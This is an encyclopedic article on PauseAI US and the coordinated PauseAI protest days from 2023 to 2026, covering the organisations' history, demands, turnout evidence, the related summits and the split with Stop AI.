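# PauseAI US in the international PauseAI protest days

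## PauseAI, PauseAI US and the first international protest day, 2023

PauseAI is an international protest movement that asks governments to halt the training of the most powerful AI systems until developers can show that these systems are safe. Much of its work is local, with volunteers handing out flyers, writing to politicians and picketing AI companies. Several times since October 2023, its groups have protested in many countries at once, usually just before or during an intergovernmental summit on AI. The first summit was at Bletchley Park in Britain in November 2023, and others followed in Seoul (May 2024), Paris (February 2025) and Delhi (February 2026). Protesters in the United States joined the first coordinated protest day. Since early 2024 they have had their own organisation, PauseAI US, which is legally separate from the international PauseAI and does not always protest on the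 same dates.

### What the movement means by a pause

Holly Elmore, who founded and runs PauseAI US, wants an indefinite, global pause. In an early 2024 podcast interview, The Inside View's *Holly Elmore on AI Pause Advocacy*, she said it would stop the development of AI more advanced than the models already in use, which would not be affected. In practice, this means stopping training runs that take significantly more resources than earlier ones. In 2024 PauseAI called for a pause on systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model when the movement began.

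Some people who worry about AI risk prefer what the blogger Scott Alexander called a "surgical" pause, in which researchers keep learning from stronger systems while that is safe and stop when a halt would do the most good. Elmore thinks this is unworkable. She argued that nobody knows at what point AI becomes too dangerous, and that anyone who did know would already have solved much of the safety problem. Governments are also slow, so advocates have to ask for a pause well before it is needed. She would drop the demand if researchers solved safety. If fifty years of pause brought no progress, she thought it might be sensible never to build the technology.

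### Two organisations under one name

Joep Meindertsma founded PauseAI in Utrecht in May 2023, after putting his job on hold because of his fears about AI. According to PauseAI's *About Us*, its first public action was a protest outside Microsoft's lobbying office in Brussels.

Elmore came to the cause separately. She has a doctorate in evolutionary biology from Harvard and a long history in effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. She was working at a think tank in spring 2023 when an open letter called for a six-month halt to training the strongest AI models. Polls then showed wide public support for regulating AI. People in AI safety had long assumed that the public would never understand the issue, and Elmore concluded that this was no longer true. She expected others to start campaigning, and when few did, she started herself. She says she lived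 at first on donations of roughly $400 to $10,000 from individuals, plus a grant made out to her personally.

Neither of today's two main organisations, PauseAI US and PauseAI Global, legally existed on the first protest day. An older version of PauseAI's *Legal information* says PauseAI US was registered as a California nonprofit corporation on 24 January 2024. The current *Legal Information* dates the Dutch foundation behind PauseAI Global, the international body, to 13 February 2024. PauseAI US is therefore legally about three weeks older than the organisation often taken for its parent. So when Elmore organised in San Francisco in 2023, she did so as an individual under a shared name.

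PauseAI US took longer to obtain 501(c)(3) status, which lets American donors deduct their gifts and which many foundations require for most of their grants. While its application was pending, it used the status of Manifund, a crowdfunding platform for charitable projects, through an arrangement called fiscal sponsorship. Donations legally went to Manifund, which kept 5 per cent and passed on the rest. A fundraiser there in late 2024 raised about $100,000. PauseAI US then closed it, announcing that it had obtained its own 501(c)(3) status. The announcement dates from around the start of 2025, though Manifund shows only approximate dates. Elmore had also begun setting up a sister body, PauseAI US Action Fund, under 501(c)(4), a category that allows more lobbying.

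The fullest account of how the two organisations divide the work comes from that fundraiser, where a donor, Michael Dickens, asked which of the two he should support and Elmore answered on behalf of PauseAI US. She wrote that Global is ideally an incubator for national groups, which then run most of the programmes. PauseAI US is one such group, and its programmes were protests and lobbying. Lobbying was the main reason for the legal split, because an organisation that lobbies in the United States has to follow American rules closely, and lobbying mostly happens within national borders.

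She then compared the two as options for donors. PauseAI US had three full-time employees, including Felix De Simone, a lobbyist in Washington. Global had no full-time employees and relied on volunteers in leading positions, and its head, Meindertsma, was also running a company. She credited Global with the larger online community and the better website. Overall, she judged that PauseAI US was better run and would grow better, and that donors should prefer it.

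Elmore made this comparison as a director asking for money, and she said openly that she was biased. A donor could have checked the staffing figures, but "better run" was harder to check, and nobody from Global replied in that exchange. The comparison is also dated. Global now has a chief executive, Maxime Fournes, and Meindertsma chairs its board. On its website, PauseAI lists Elmore among the heads of its national chapters and describes those organisations as running their own campaigns. What both organisations have published is consistent with the broad division she described, in which Global coordinates and PauseAI US campaigns in America, but it doesn't support her ranking of the two.

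### Why PauseAI US protests

In the same 2024 appeal, PauseAI US explained why it spent scarce money and volunteer time on street protests. It expected to have its main effect by shifting the Overton window, the range of policies that the public and politicians will seriously discuss, rather than by winning the treaty it asks for. That shift would make milder safety measures easier to pass. The group reasoned that protests attract journalists, the coverage reaches people who have never thought about the issue, public opinion moves, and elected officials respond.

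A second argument for protesting is that without protests, people reasonably ask why nobody is in the streets if AI companies are doing something so dangerous. PauseAI US called this a "missing mood". Elmore made a related point on The Inside View. Outsiders find it confusing when people who warn of catastrophe work for the companies building the technology and go to the same parties as their executives, while people holding signs outside an office are easier to understand.

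Protests also hold the organisation together. PauseAI US described them as the core of its in-person volunteering and local social life. In 2024 it planned a protest every quarter, with flyering and a social event every month in between. Elmore wants that network in place early. Many of her colleagues expected the public to rise up by itself after a "warning shot", an AI accident bad enough to frighten people but not to destroy them. She replied that lasting movements are seldom spontaneous, because somebody has usually organised beforehand, and that there may be no warning shot.

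PauseAI US has since changed its emphasis. On its current donation page, it lists media, volunteer groups and grassroots lobbying as its three programmes and mentions protests only as one way of getting the message out. It reports having more than 50 local groups in 25 states.

Even the people promoting the first international day had not settled any of these reasons. On 12 October 2023 Joseph Miller, Elmore and Meindertsma published *The International PauseAI Protest*, a post that advertised the event and listed open questions about it. One was hardware overhang, the concern that if chips keep improving during a pause, developers could make a sudden and dangerous leap when it ends. Other questions were about protest itself. Advocacy might give politicians a public mandate to regulate, or it might make a pause look like the project of extremists. It might also use up goodwill that other safety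 advocates had built inside companies and governments. Miller, Elmore and Meindertsma left these questions unanswered, but they said the current level of risk was clearly unacceptable and reminded readers that they would either attend or not.

### The plan for 21 October 2023

The date fell eleven days before the Bletchley Park summit. PauseAI had little hope that the summit would go far enough on its own. Matt Clifford, the British prime minister's representative for the event, had said that a pause would be premature and that he did not expect the summit to produce "hard controls".

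The announcements differ on how many places were to take part. Elmore's *TOMORROW*, posted on the forum LessWrong on 20 October, listed seven cities in six countries: San Francisco, Boston, London, The Hague, Melbourne, Ottawa and Copenhagen. The press release from PauseAI (2023), which survives in a mirror of its web page for the day, listed eight cities, each in a different country. It has the same cities as Elmore's post, except that it includes Jerusalem and Berlin and leaves out Boston, so San Francisco is its only US city.

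PauseAI never explained the mismatch, and the mirrored page carries both versions. Most likely, plans changed and nobody corrected the release. The 12 October post gave a third figure, seven countries. Elmore's list is the better guide to the final plan because it went out the day before and had sign-up links for individual cities, and because she again spoke of seven protests a few months later. A group called Align the World, rather than PauseAI, organised the Ottawa protest.

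The protesters had separate demands for three audiences.

- **Policymakers** should not let companies build a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than humans. Rules and restrictions on hardware should apply before training starts, because a new capability is very hard to contain once it exists.
- **Companies** should say publicly that they support a pause in principle. PauseAI accepted that many of them were afraid of the technology but felt trapped in a race, and asked those whose leaders had signed warnings about extinction to show that they would rather not build it if they had the choice.
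- **Summit invitees** should put safety ahead of economic growth.

PauseAI (2023) reused the second and third of these word for word on its own website for a protest at Bletchley Park on 1 November, which is good reason to trust the mirror's text.

The demands vary in how specific they are. The demand to policymakers describes a law, at least in outline. The demand to companies is only for a statement, which they could have made without stopping anything, and the demand to summit invitees concerns their attitude. None of the demands sets a threshold, although one reader of Elmore's post knew the campaign's line as "stronger than gpt4". That reader hesitated to pass the invitation on, thinking that people who regularly go to protests would find it "a ridiculously lightweight ask". Another reader asked why the protest targeted the scaling-up of models and not chips. An organiser answered that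 it was aimed at governments and their plans for regulation, and that controlling access to computing power was the quickest way for them to limit new frontier models, the most capable systems of the day.

### What happened in San Francisco and Boston

The San Francisco protest took place in a park, and the participants wore orange shirts. The only attendance figure comes from an attendee who commented on Elmore's post that about "30-40 people showed up." The attendee also estimated that the protest lasted two hours, that 2,000 to 3,000 people noticed it while walking or driving past, and that perhaps one group in four took a flyer. Some drivers honked in support.

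The writer already knew about 80 per cent of the participants in person from the Bay Area's overlapping circles of rationalists, effective altruists and AI alignment researchers. The writer thought PauseAI had not so far set off an independent protest movement. These observations are more telling because the writer was sympathetic. One attendee's estimates are weak evidence, but someone who knew most of a crowd of 35 is unlikely to be badly wrong about its size or the share they knew.

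No attendance figure, eyewitness account or press report of the Boston protest has come to light. Elmore's later reference to seven protests suggests that it went ahead. Campaign for AI Safety (2023), an allied advocacy group, wrote afterwards that people around the world had taken part, but it didn't name cities or give numbers. Boston is therefore best listed as a planned event, with some indirect evidence that it took place.

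Commenters in the same thread argued about whether the day was worth the effort. The organiser of the San Francisco protest, evidently Elmore, put the cash cost at around $2,000, excluding her own salary, and called that cheap. The attendee objected that the participants bore most of the cost, and that valuing their time at $100 an hour gave a more realistic figure of over $10,000. Two hours for 35 people comes to $7,000 at that rate, so the estimate holds only if it also counts some travel and preparation time. Others doubted that free time on a Saturday should be valued like working hours, and one participant said they would have paid to be there.

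A harsher critic rejected protests altogether, arguing that they reduce a subtle question to what fits on a placard, that they commit a movement to positions it may later regret, and that anyone with a background in AI safety has better things to do. The critic also believed that nearly everybody already knew about the problem. One commenter disputed this from personal experience, saying that people outside tech circles worried about AI in general but knew of extinction risk only from popular fiction. A protest that mostly gathers people from within AI safety does little to inform them directly. It has to reach them through the media, and PauseAI US's own case for protests depends on this.

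### The claim to be the largest

Before the protests, the organisers predicted a record in three different wordings. Elmore promised the largest AI safety protest to date, the post of 12 October advertised "the biggest AI protest ever", and the press release predicted the largest protest for an AI moratorium "by a wide margin". *New Pause AI demand for moratorium* (Foot, 2023), published in a local newspaper before the London protest, predicted the group's "biggest protest yet".

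The claim holds by number of places among the protests that PauseAI recorded. PauseAI lists twelve events that year before 21 October, each in a single place. Besides Elmore's own earlier protest, two of these were in the United States, at OpenAI in San Francisco on 20 May and at the United Nations building in New York on 3 June.

Attendance is harder to compare. Elmore counted 25 people at her protest outside Meta's San Francisco office on 29 September, where she objected to the company's release of its model weights, the files that let anyone run a model. The 30 to 40 in October was a modest increase. Nobody published a worldwide total for October, so the "wide margin" cannot be checked, but with seven cities taking part, the total very probably exceeded that of any earlier AI safety protest. PauseAI does not seem to consider the day a landmark, as its published milestones go from the founding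 to the Bletchley Park protest of November 2023 and leave out 21 October.

The press coverage disappointed Elmore too. The smaller Meta protest had drawn more journalists than she could comfortably handle, and she had prepared for the same again. She said on The Inside View that she did not really know why it didn't happen, but her best guess was that the Meta protest had been new and had an obvious story, with a company in the building and people outside who wanted it to stop. A protest in a California park, in solidarity with protests elsewhere about a meeting in England, was perhaps "too tenuous". Partly for that reason, she chose OpenAI as her next target, in February 2024. American protesters rejoined the international protests in May 2024, a week before the next summit, in Seoul. Gordon (2024), in *Why Protesters Are Demanding Pause on AI Development*, reported protests in thirteen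 countries, including the United States.

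## The protests of 13 May 2024 before the Seoul summit

The second international protest day fell on Monday 13 May 2024, eight days before the AI Seoul Summit opened. Gordon, who covered the London protest for TIME, counted protests in thirteen countries. DailyAI's *PauseAI protestors demand a halt to training of AI models* (2024) reported protests in fourteen cities, including San Francisco and New York. A group in Portland, Oregon, had also announced a protest. Of these three US cities, only San Francisco has a published account of what happened.

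The two totals are consistent if twelve countries had one protest each and the United States had two, which would exclude a protest in Portland. But neither total is reliable enough to rule Portland out. DailyAI quoted PauseAI's website and a post on X but no participants, so its number may be the number PauseAI planned. The plan had grown since an early draft of the call, which listed only San Francisco and Berlin.

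### San Francisco

About a dozen people rallied outside OpenAI's headquarters that morning, according to KQED, a public broadcaster in San Francisco. One sign read "Quit your job at OpenAI. Trust your conscience" and another "When in doubt, pause."

Liron Shapira, whom KQED introduced as a spokesperson for PauseAI, said AI companies were only a few steps from systems more intelligent than humanity. He argued that nobody knows how to control such systems and that there is no turning back once they exist, so development should pause until researchers understand more. He wanted the summit to set a precedent that companies have no right to decide on their own to release ever more advanced AI. The urgency of his case depends on such systems being close, because if they were decades away, researchers could work on control without a pause. KQED quoted no evidence from him about the timing.

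A dozen was a small turnout even for this movement, well below the 30 to 40 of October 2023. That protest was on a Saturday, and a Monday morning is harder for people with jobs, which may account for much of the drop. The timing doesn't explain London's larger turnout, since Gordon saw "20 or so" protesters there on the same Monday. But both reporters gave round figures, so the real gap between the two cities may have been only a few people.

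The smaller crowd did get press attention. While the protesters stood outside OpenAI, the company presented GPT-4o in a livestream. The new version of its main model responded faster and had new audio and video abilities, including reading a person's mood from their face. KQED covered the launch and the protest in one article. That fits Elmore's guess that the October protest had lacked an obvious story, though a single article is weak evidence.

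The overlap was probably a coincidence, since PauseAI's draft call already gave the date, tied it to the summit and didn't mention OpenAI. OpenAI did not answer KQED's request for comment.

The launch also showed that the demand's threshold was unclear. DailyAI reported that the protesters wanted a halt to training models more powerful than GPT-4, and it described GPT-4o as a "more powerful iteration" of GPT-4. KQED put the threshold at systems more powerful than ChatGPT, a product that has run on several models. A law would need a measure of power that could determine whether an upgrade like GPT-4o exceeds the threshold, but neither the two articles nor the draft call gives one.

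### Who organised it

Nothing published on the day credits PauseAI US with the San Francisco protest. KQED named only "PauseAI" and quoted Meindertsma rather than Elmore. But Elmore explained in *Please vote for PauseAI US in the Donation Election* that "PauseAI" is the name of the whole movement and PauseAI US is its official organisation in the United States, so a reporter could easily use the shorter name for either.

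PauseAI US or its volunteers probably ran the San Francisco protest under the movement's common name, though no source confirms this. Protesters had also gathered at OpenAI's headquarters in February 2024, and a copy of PauseAI's page for that event on Longterm Wiki lists Elmore as a contact, with the title of PauseAI US director. Later that year, PauseAI US told donors that it protested at the offices of AI companies, including OpenAI, and sometimes in support of international cooperation. The May protest fits both descriptions.

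### New York and Portland

Only one outlet, DailyAI, reported the New York protest, putting the city first in its list but giving no details that could be checked. Nobody seems to have published where the protesters met, who organised them or how many came. A local group, PauseAI NYC, existed that year, and its *Summit of the Future Demonstration* advertised a September gathering at the United Nations headquarters. The group would be the obvious candidate for organiser of the May protest, but the advertisement does not mention that event.

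Portland, by contrast, has a detailed plan but no report. Portland Effective Altruism and Rationality, a local club for people interested in effective altruism and the rationalist community, published the plan in a notice titled *PauseAI Protest*. Members were to meet at 4.30 in the afternoon on the Portland State University campus to make signs, march to Pioneer Square, protest there for an hour from 5.45, and walk back for a debrief with optional drinks. It is not known whether they did. The lack of press coverage means little, because Gordon's article went online at 4.20 Portland time, before the club was due to meet, and Gordon named countries rather than cities.

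The San Francisco crowd of October 2023 had come largely from effective altruist and rationalist circles. In Portland, one such group organised the event, and its notice encouraged anyone who had never been to one of its meetings to get in touch before coming. This was a sensible precaution because the meeting point was a private building, but it was unlikely to attract strangers.

### Ministers in Seoul and engineers in San Francisco

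PauseAI addressed its international call to ministers. According to website text quoted by DailyAI, the aim was to persuade the few ministers going to Seoul "to be the adults in the room". PauseAI reasoned that no country or company would give up its advantage by stopping for long while others carried on, so a pause had to be global. PauseAI's *Why we need AI Safety Summits* adds that a global pause needs a treaty, and that a summit is the place for governments to negotiate one. Some ministers had not planned to attend, and PauseAI wanted to change their minds. Meindertsma told KQED that the people in the room had to realise that "they are the only ones who have the power to stop this race".

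PauseAI cites two treaties as precedents, the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, and the Stockholm Convention of 2001 on long-lasting pollutants. Both show that states can agree to restrict a harmful product. But DailyAI noted that world leaders accept the dangers behind other protest causes, such as nuclear weapons and climate change, more widely than they accept the danger of AI, and the treaties are less help with that difficulty. Researchers were also divided. Gordon noted that Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the three "godfathers" of deep learning, saw a risk of human extinction, while the third, Yann LeCun of Meta, firmly disagreed.

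The protesters also wanted the summit to set up an international AI safety agency modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. DailyAI noted that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had suggested something similar. The protesters outside OpenAI and Altman could therefore agree on an agency, at least in broad terms, but they differed on whether companies should keep training stronger models in the meantime.

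Telling OpenAI's staff to quit was a different kind of request because it needed no government action. It also went beyond the draft call, reused from 2023, in which PauseAI asked companies only for a statement. The request fits poorly with the argument that one company cannot stop because its rivals would carry on. If that is true, engineers who quit would slow OpenAI but might not slow the race. The sign makes more sense as an appeal to individual conscience, or as a line for journalists to quote.

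Semafor reported that OpenAI's chief scientist, a co-founder, quit in the week of the protest along with other members of its "superalignment" team, whose task was to make extremely powerful AI safe, and that OpenAI then disbanded the team. Nothing connects these departures with the protest by a dozen people. But they do show a drawback of the sign's advice to leave, because the employees most likely to follow it are those already worried about safety, and the company then has fewer of them.

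London's protesters chose a target closer to the call, the government department responsible for science and technology. Gordon recorded broader complaints there than KQED reported from San Francisco, where the quoted arguments were all about control. One London speaker argued that AI companies could not be trusted because of how they treated workers and took other people's writing and art to train their models. A freelance writer said that demand for her work had fallen sharply since ChatGPT appeared, though she mainly feared what later systems might do. Portland's notice was the mildest. It urged decision-makers to "prioritize responsible AI development" and didn't mention a pause except in the name PauseAI.

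### The dispute over breaking the law

The San Francisco signs were confrontational, but KQED reported no arrests or blocked doors. Some activists around PauseAI wanted to go further. The February protest at OpenAI had two contacts, Elmore and Sam Kirchner of the group No AGI. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can match or outdo people at most work. Kirchner objected to it on more than safety grounds, arguing that even if it killed nobody, it would take away work in which people find meaning. That year Kirchner and Guido Reichstadter, who had also been involved in PauseAI, founded a separate group, Stop AI.

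*Pause AI and Stop AI* (Goldman, 2026) quotes Elmore as saying of the two men, "I kicked them out." By her account, they were pushing for illegal civil disobedience, which PauseAI rejects. Goldman does not give the month they were removed, so it may have happened before or after 13 May.

PauseAI's insistence on lawful protest follows from its aims. Elmore described her work as "democratic change through democratic means", and she said PauseAI vets volunteers and controls its message tightly to avoid being associated with extreme views. PauseAI US also lobbies politicians, which is harder to do if colleagues are in court for blocking a doorway. The notice for the local event in Portland bound everyone to PauseAI's code of conduct, which requires nonviolence and obedience to the law and asks protesters to favour "constructive action over doom".

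Stop AI makes a stronger demand. At a later protest covered by KTVU's *'Stop AI' organization protest outside OpenAI headquarters*, its members called for the company to close and for a permanent government ban on AGI. One of them argued that nobody can prove a smarter-than-human system will stay safe forever, and that nobody should build one without such proof. The group said at least six people would risk arrest by sitting in front of OpenAI's doors. The argument about proof supports a ban more than it supports breaking the law, but the two go together easily, because people who think no safety test could ever be good enough have little to negotiate about and so little to lose by annoying the negotiators. Valerie Sizemore, one of Stop AI's later leaders, told Goldman that another reason for organising nonviolent action was to give people "something other than violence to do".

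Elmore was speaking in April 2026, days after a man allegedly tried to firebomb Altman's home. Reporters had found that the suspect had posted on PauseAI's public chat server, so she had good reason to stress how firmly her organisation had dealt with rule-breakers. Goldman's article doesn't include the founders' version of the split. Stop AI said it had always been nonviolent and had removed both men in 2025.

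Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher critical of both groups, thinks the argument over legal methods misses the main danger. She told Goldman that Elmore never advocates violence, but that talk of imminent extinction can radicalise anxious young followers. Mauro Lubrano, who studies anti-technology extremism at the University of Bath, warned against grouping campaigners for regulation or a pause with people who attack technology violently. He added that ignoring these campaigners' concerns can cause resentment. A code of conduct can keep a protest lawful, which answers part of Weiss-Blatt's worry, but it cannot restrain someone who reads the warnings online and never joins.

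### What the summit produced

South Korea and Britain co-hosted the summit on 21 and 22 May. Freshfields' *Seoul Summit sees further developments in international governance of frontier AI* (2024) notes that most meetings took place online. This was a poor start for PauseAI's campaign, which relied on ministers negotiating a treaty face to face. KQED had reported before the summit that attendance would be much lower than at Bletchley Park. In the end, 27 countries signed a statement, compared with 28 at Bletchley.

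In that statement, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, governments agreed to work together on guidelines for safety testing and on thresholds for severe risks, such as an AI system helping someone build biological or chemical weapons. Sixteen companies, including most of the leading developers, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, each promising to publish a policy on how it will test its models for dangerous abilities and respond to what it finds. Governments also agreed to link their AI safety institutes, the public bodies that study and test advanced models, in an international network.

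The summit delivered little of what the protesters had demanded. Governments neither agreed a treaty nor began negotiating one. The network connected national institutes but had none of the inspection powers that make the atomic energy agency a model for campaigners. Shapira had hoped for a precedent against companies deciding alone, but the company commitments were voluntary, and each company set its own risk thresholds. The commitment closest to a pause was a promise not to develop or deploy a model at all if its maker could not keep the risk below those thresholds. PauseAI was unimpressed and said that companies had ignored earlier voluntary commitments. The protesters had also asked ministers to put safety ahead of economic growth, but the summit made innovation and inclusivity priorities alongside safety.

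The summit's achievements had origins well before 13 May. CSIS's *The AI Seoul Summit* traces much of them to the Bletchley summit, where Britain and the United States announced their safety institutes and governments commissioned the scientific report whose interim version appeared as the Seoul meeting opened. The new network of institutes, whose ten founding members did not include China, scheduled its first meeting for November 2024 in San Francisco. PauseAI does not claim credit for Seoul, but it points out that the British government announced the Bletchley summit five weeks after the first PauseAI protest.

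## Later protest days from November 2024

### November 2024: safety institutes meet in San Francisco

The network of AI safety institutes that governments had agreed on in Seoul first met in San Francisco on 20 and 21 November 2024. The US Commerce and State Departments hosted the meeting, so American protesters could address their own government. In *2024 November SF AI Safety Summit* (2024), a planning thread for PauseAI members, the organiser who opened the discussion called the meeting a unique opportunity. The organiser complained that France, which was preparing the next full summit, had removed all focus on safety and put an AI sceptic in charge, while the San Francisco meeting would be entirely about safety. This contrast was slightly overstated, because the institutes were also going to help prepare for the Paris summit, according to *Brussels to the Bay*, a notice from the EU's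 diplomatic service (EEAS).

The organiser suggested getting China invited, protesting in San Francisco and writing to the people attending. In its international call, PauseAI (2024) asked why China was missing and where Beijing's own safety institute was, and warned that the AI race would not stop without China's involvement. This follows from PauseAI's older argument that no country will pause for long while others carry on. But the institutes had no authority to agree a pause. An invitation might have helped Chinese and Western researchers compare methods, though that would have fallen far short of a treaty.

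PauseAI US advertised a protest for 22 November, the day after the meeting ended. Its fundraising appeal put the sign-up link directly after a list of company offices, "like Meta, OpenAI, or Anthropic". The protest was most likely planned for one of those offices, perhaps Anthropic's, but the sentence was about where the group protests in general, so the venue is uncertain. There is no known report of the protest or its turnout. PauseAI's published milestones omit November 2024, going from the Seoul protests straight to Paris.

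The best-documented American contribution to this international day was a set of emails to people attending the San Francisco meeting. Felix De Simone, PauseAI US's lobbyist, ran workshops where members of the public wrote the emails. PauseAI US described them as supportive messages expressing hope for a global treaty.

Local events could be tiny. At the University of Victoria in Canada, the host planned to stand on the main quad between classes and told anyone who found nobody there to pick up a sign and start talking to people.

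### February 2025: two dates, three weeks apart

For the Paris summit of 10 and 11 February 2025, PauseAI's *Next International Protest* listed protests in 18 places in 16 countries from 7 to 11 February. Twelve were in Europe, including three in Norway. New York was the only one in the United States.

PauseAI complained that the French agenda covered work, innovation, culture and trust but gave very little time to safety. It wanted delegates to work on treaties against the most serious risks, plan international bodies to enforce them, and share advice on what each country could do. It also dropped GPT-4 as the threshold for a pause and now wanted to stop the training of systems "more powerful than the most advanced AI". The new wording avoids tying the demand to an ageing model, but it needs a date, because the most advanced system changes with each release.

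The New York group planned to protest on three days, from Sunday 9 to Tuesday 11 February. PauseAI NYC's *NYC AI Safety Protest for Paris AI Summit (SUNDAY)* and *NYC AI Safety Protest for Paris AI Summit (TUESDAY)* both give the Puck Building in Manhattan as the location. The notices mention 17 other protests, which agrees with the international list.

PauseAI NYC emphasized existing harms more than the international call did. It listed fake news, deepfakes, discrimination, autonomous weapons and environmental damage, among others, before turning to future dangers. It hoped that delegates would "vote to enforce AI safety at an international level". Earlier summits had produced joint statements and voluntary commitments but had not made decisions of this kind.

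No turnout figure for New York has been found. PauseAI says the Paris protests were larger than those before Seoul and that Kenya joined them, although the advance list included no Kenyan city. The plan evidently changed, so New York's listing does not prove that all three American events took place.

PauseAI US supporters announced protests in several American metropolitan areas for a different date, Friday 28 February, 17 days after the Paris summit ended. The announcement did not include the cities or a reason for the separate date, and turnout is unknown. According to the announcement, PauseAI and PauseAI US were legally distinct, but it referred readers to the international website for more detailed resources.

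The announcement addressed a common worry among people in AI safety that protests would give the public a bad impression of the whole field. It invited doubters to come along. Most local branches were small and friendly, so a few newcomers could influence the style of the protests and the direction of the organisation.

This is a good recruiting pitch but a weak answer to the worry that protests do harm. People who have that worry are the least likely to join a protest, and the harm could happen before they had changed anything. If a branch is small enough for a thoughtful newcomer to steer, a reckless newcomer could steer it too. PauseAI had already had that problem with the two men who went on to found Stop AI.

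Elmore had faced a related question in November in the comments on PauseAI US (2024), a fundraising post. A reader feared that public advocacy would polarise the debate and asked what Donald Trump's return to the presidency would mean. She replied that the group was bipartisan and would keep the same message whoever was in office, and that a harder political climate was a reason to stay. De Simone told another reader that he had spoken to 16 congressional offices, deliberately choosing members of both parties, and had presented a pause as "pro-safe innovation" rather than anti-innovation. That framing may reduce polarisation in a private meeting, but it is harder to convey on a placard.

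### Vigils in autumn 2025

The next coordinated campaign was tied to a book rather than a summit. In September 2025 Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which argues that superintelligent AI would kill everyone. PauseAI's campaign page of the same name listed eight events in four countries. Half were in the United States: San Francisco on 4 October, Phoenix on 8 October, Pittsburgh on 9 October and New York on 11 October. The American share was much larger than in the Paris call.

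PauseAI advertised the events as book readings that would encourage people to support a treaty. The local groups made them sound more like protests. PauseAI's *'If Anyone Builds It Everyone Dies' AI Safety Vigil* invited people to Union Square in New York "in parallel with other PauseAI protests", and called for binding regulation from American leaders and companies. PauseAI Phoenix's *Phoenix vigil against AI harms* offered candles, a reading and refreshments in a coffee shop after closing time.

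These events, unlike most, have attendance counts. The event pages list 24 people as having attended in New York and six in Phoenix, and PauseAIPGH's *'If Anyone Builds It Everyone Dies' AI Safety Vigil* lists one in Pittsburgh. The counts depend on online registration, so they can miss people who came without registering and include people who registered but didn't come. They are good evidence that the events were small, but they don't establish exact attendance.

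Some of the claims in the invitations were careless. The New York notice and PauseAI Phoenix both listed unpredictably launching nuclear weapons among the things current AI models do. No AI model has launched a nuclear weapon, and the claim makes sense only as a reference to simulated war games. A reader who notices this has reason to distrust the rest of the notice, and critics of protests had feared similar damage.

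American supporters also lobbied that year. PauseAI reported that its volunteers were among those who urged senators to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. The Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1, a margin too large for a small group of volunteers to have been decisive.

### 2026: emails for Delhi and a rally at the Capitol

PauseAI responded to the Delhi summit of February 2026 mainly with a petition and emails to politicians. Matilda da Rui, who works for PauseAI, and Maxime Fournes, its chief executive, write in *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it* that twelve national groups took part and that supporters sent thousands of emails to representatives in fourteen countries. They don't say whether the United States was among the fourteen, and they explicitly leave PauseAI US out of their account. PauseAI's list of actions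 from that time includes no American street protest for the Delhi summit.

PauseAI did protest in Europe that month. It called a demonstration outside the European Parliament for 23 February, and its British group helped organise a march in London on 28 February. PauseAI (2026) put the London crowd at more than 300.

According to Da Rui and Fournes, PauseAI had no way of tracking participation until the email tool gave it actual numbers. This helps explain the poor record of earlier campaigns.

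PauseAI US concentrated on Washington. From 11 to 14 April it held PauseCon, which it described as its first nationwide conference on grassroots lobbying. Volunteers learned how to approach Congress and then met their representatives' staff. They asked for a treaty to halt frontier AI development and for public statements about the risk of extinction. As a more moderate option, they could ask the offices to support the AI Risk Evaluation Act, a bill from one Republican and one Democratic senator.

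The rally took place on Monday 13 April, on the lawn in front of the Capitol. PauseAI DC, the local group, had announced a two-hour demonstration with a permit from the Capitol Police. De Simone, in *A future worth fighting for*, put attendance at close to 100 and said that dozens of volunteers from 18 states had come to meet their representatives. He is an organiser, so his figure may be too high, but it is the largest on record for a PauseAI US protest and far above the dozen people who protested outside OpenAI in May 2024. Much of the increase was due to the conference, which had already brought many of the likely protesters to Washington.

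The rally also shows how misleading online sign-ups can be. Before the event, the page where PauseAI DC advertised it showed two attendees.

De Simone's speech answered the argument that America must build superintelligence before China does. He argued that if nobody can control such a system, it makes no difference who builds it first, so both countries have a reason to stop. He cited the Cold War agreements that ended above-ground nuclear tests and banned intermediate-range missiles. These show that bitter rivals can make a deal when both fear the alternative. But each government would have to believe that the danger is real and that the other side will keep its word. A government that expects to control its own AI will still want to build superintelligence first.

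One sympathetic attendee said the rally attracted little attention from passers-by, and suspected that people in Washington see too many protests to notice another. The press was more interested in the attack on Altman's home three days earlier. Elmore told Goldman that she began getting questions about the suspect as soon as she landed in Washington. She spent the following days alternating between work she was proud of and commenting on a crime she had nothing to do with. Goldman's article about the attack included a photograph of Elmore at a demonstration on Capitol Hill but mentioned the demonstration only briefly.

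### Larger marches under another name

By then another group, Stop the AI Race, had drawn a larger American crowd than the Capitol rally. The campaign, organised by Michaël Trazzi and others, marched through San Francisco on 21 March 2026 from Anthropic's headquarters to the offices of OpenAI and xAI. Tech Newsday's *AI safety groups protest in San Francisco, demand development pause* (2026) reported nearly 200 protesters, including members of PauseAI. *Reflections on the largest AI safety protest in US history*, an essay by one of the speakers, suggests the total was closer to 150. By either count, the march was smaller than the London protest.

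Futurism reported that Trazzi called it the biggest AI safety protest in US history. The known turnouts are consistent with that, but Trazzi added that protests against AI on other grounds, such as opposition to data centres, had probably been larger.

The speaker thought most of the marchers believed AI was quite likely to kill everyone. The speaker also thought such people had mostly stayed away from earlier protests, including PauseAI's. If so, a shortage of worried people doesn't fully explain PauseAI's small American crowds. The speaker wasn't sure what had changed but guessed it was timing and branding. Flyers had drawn few people, and nearly everyone seemed to have come because they knew someone else who was going.

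The demand may also have helped. Stop the AI Race wanted the head of each major AI company to promise publicly to pause if every other major company credibly did the same. This resembles the statement PauseAI had asked companies for in 2023, but states the condition explicitly. It also addresses the companies' main excuse, because no company would have to pause alone. But if one major company anywhere in the world refuses, the others no longer have to pause.

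The campaign marched again on 11 July, from OpenAI to Anthropic. Sloan (2026), in *Report from the march to Stop the AI Race*, admired the demand's elegance and would not have joined a march against AI in general. For another march, Trazzi asked San Francisco's mayor and board of supervisors to declare an emergency and enforce a pause within the city. A city order might embarrass the companies, but they could train their models elsewhere.

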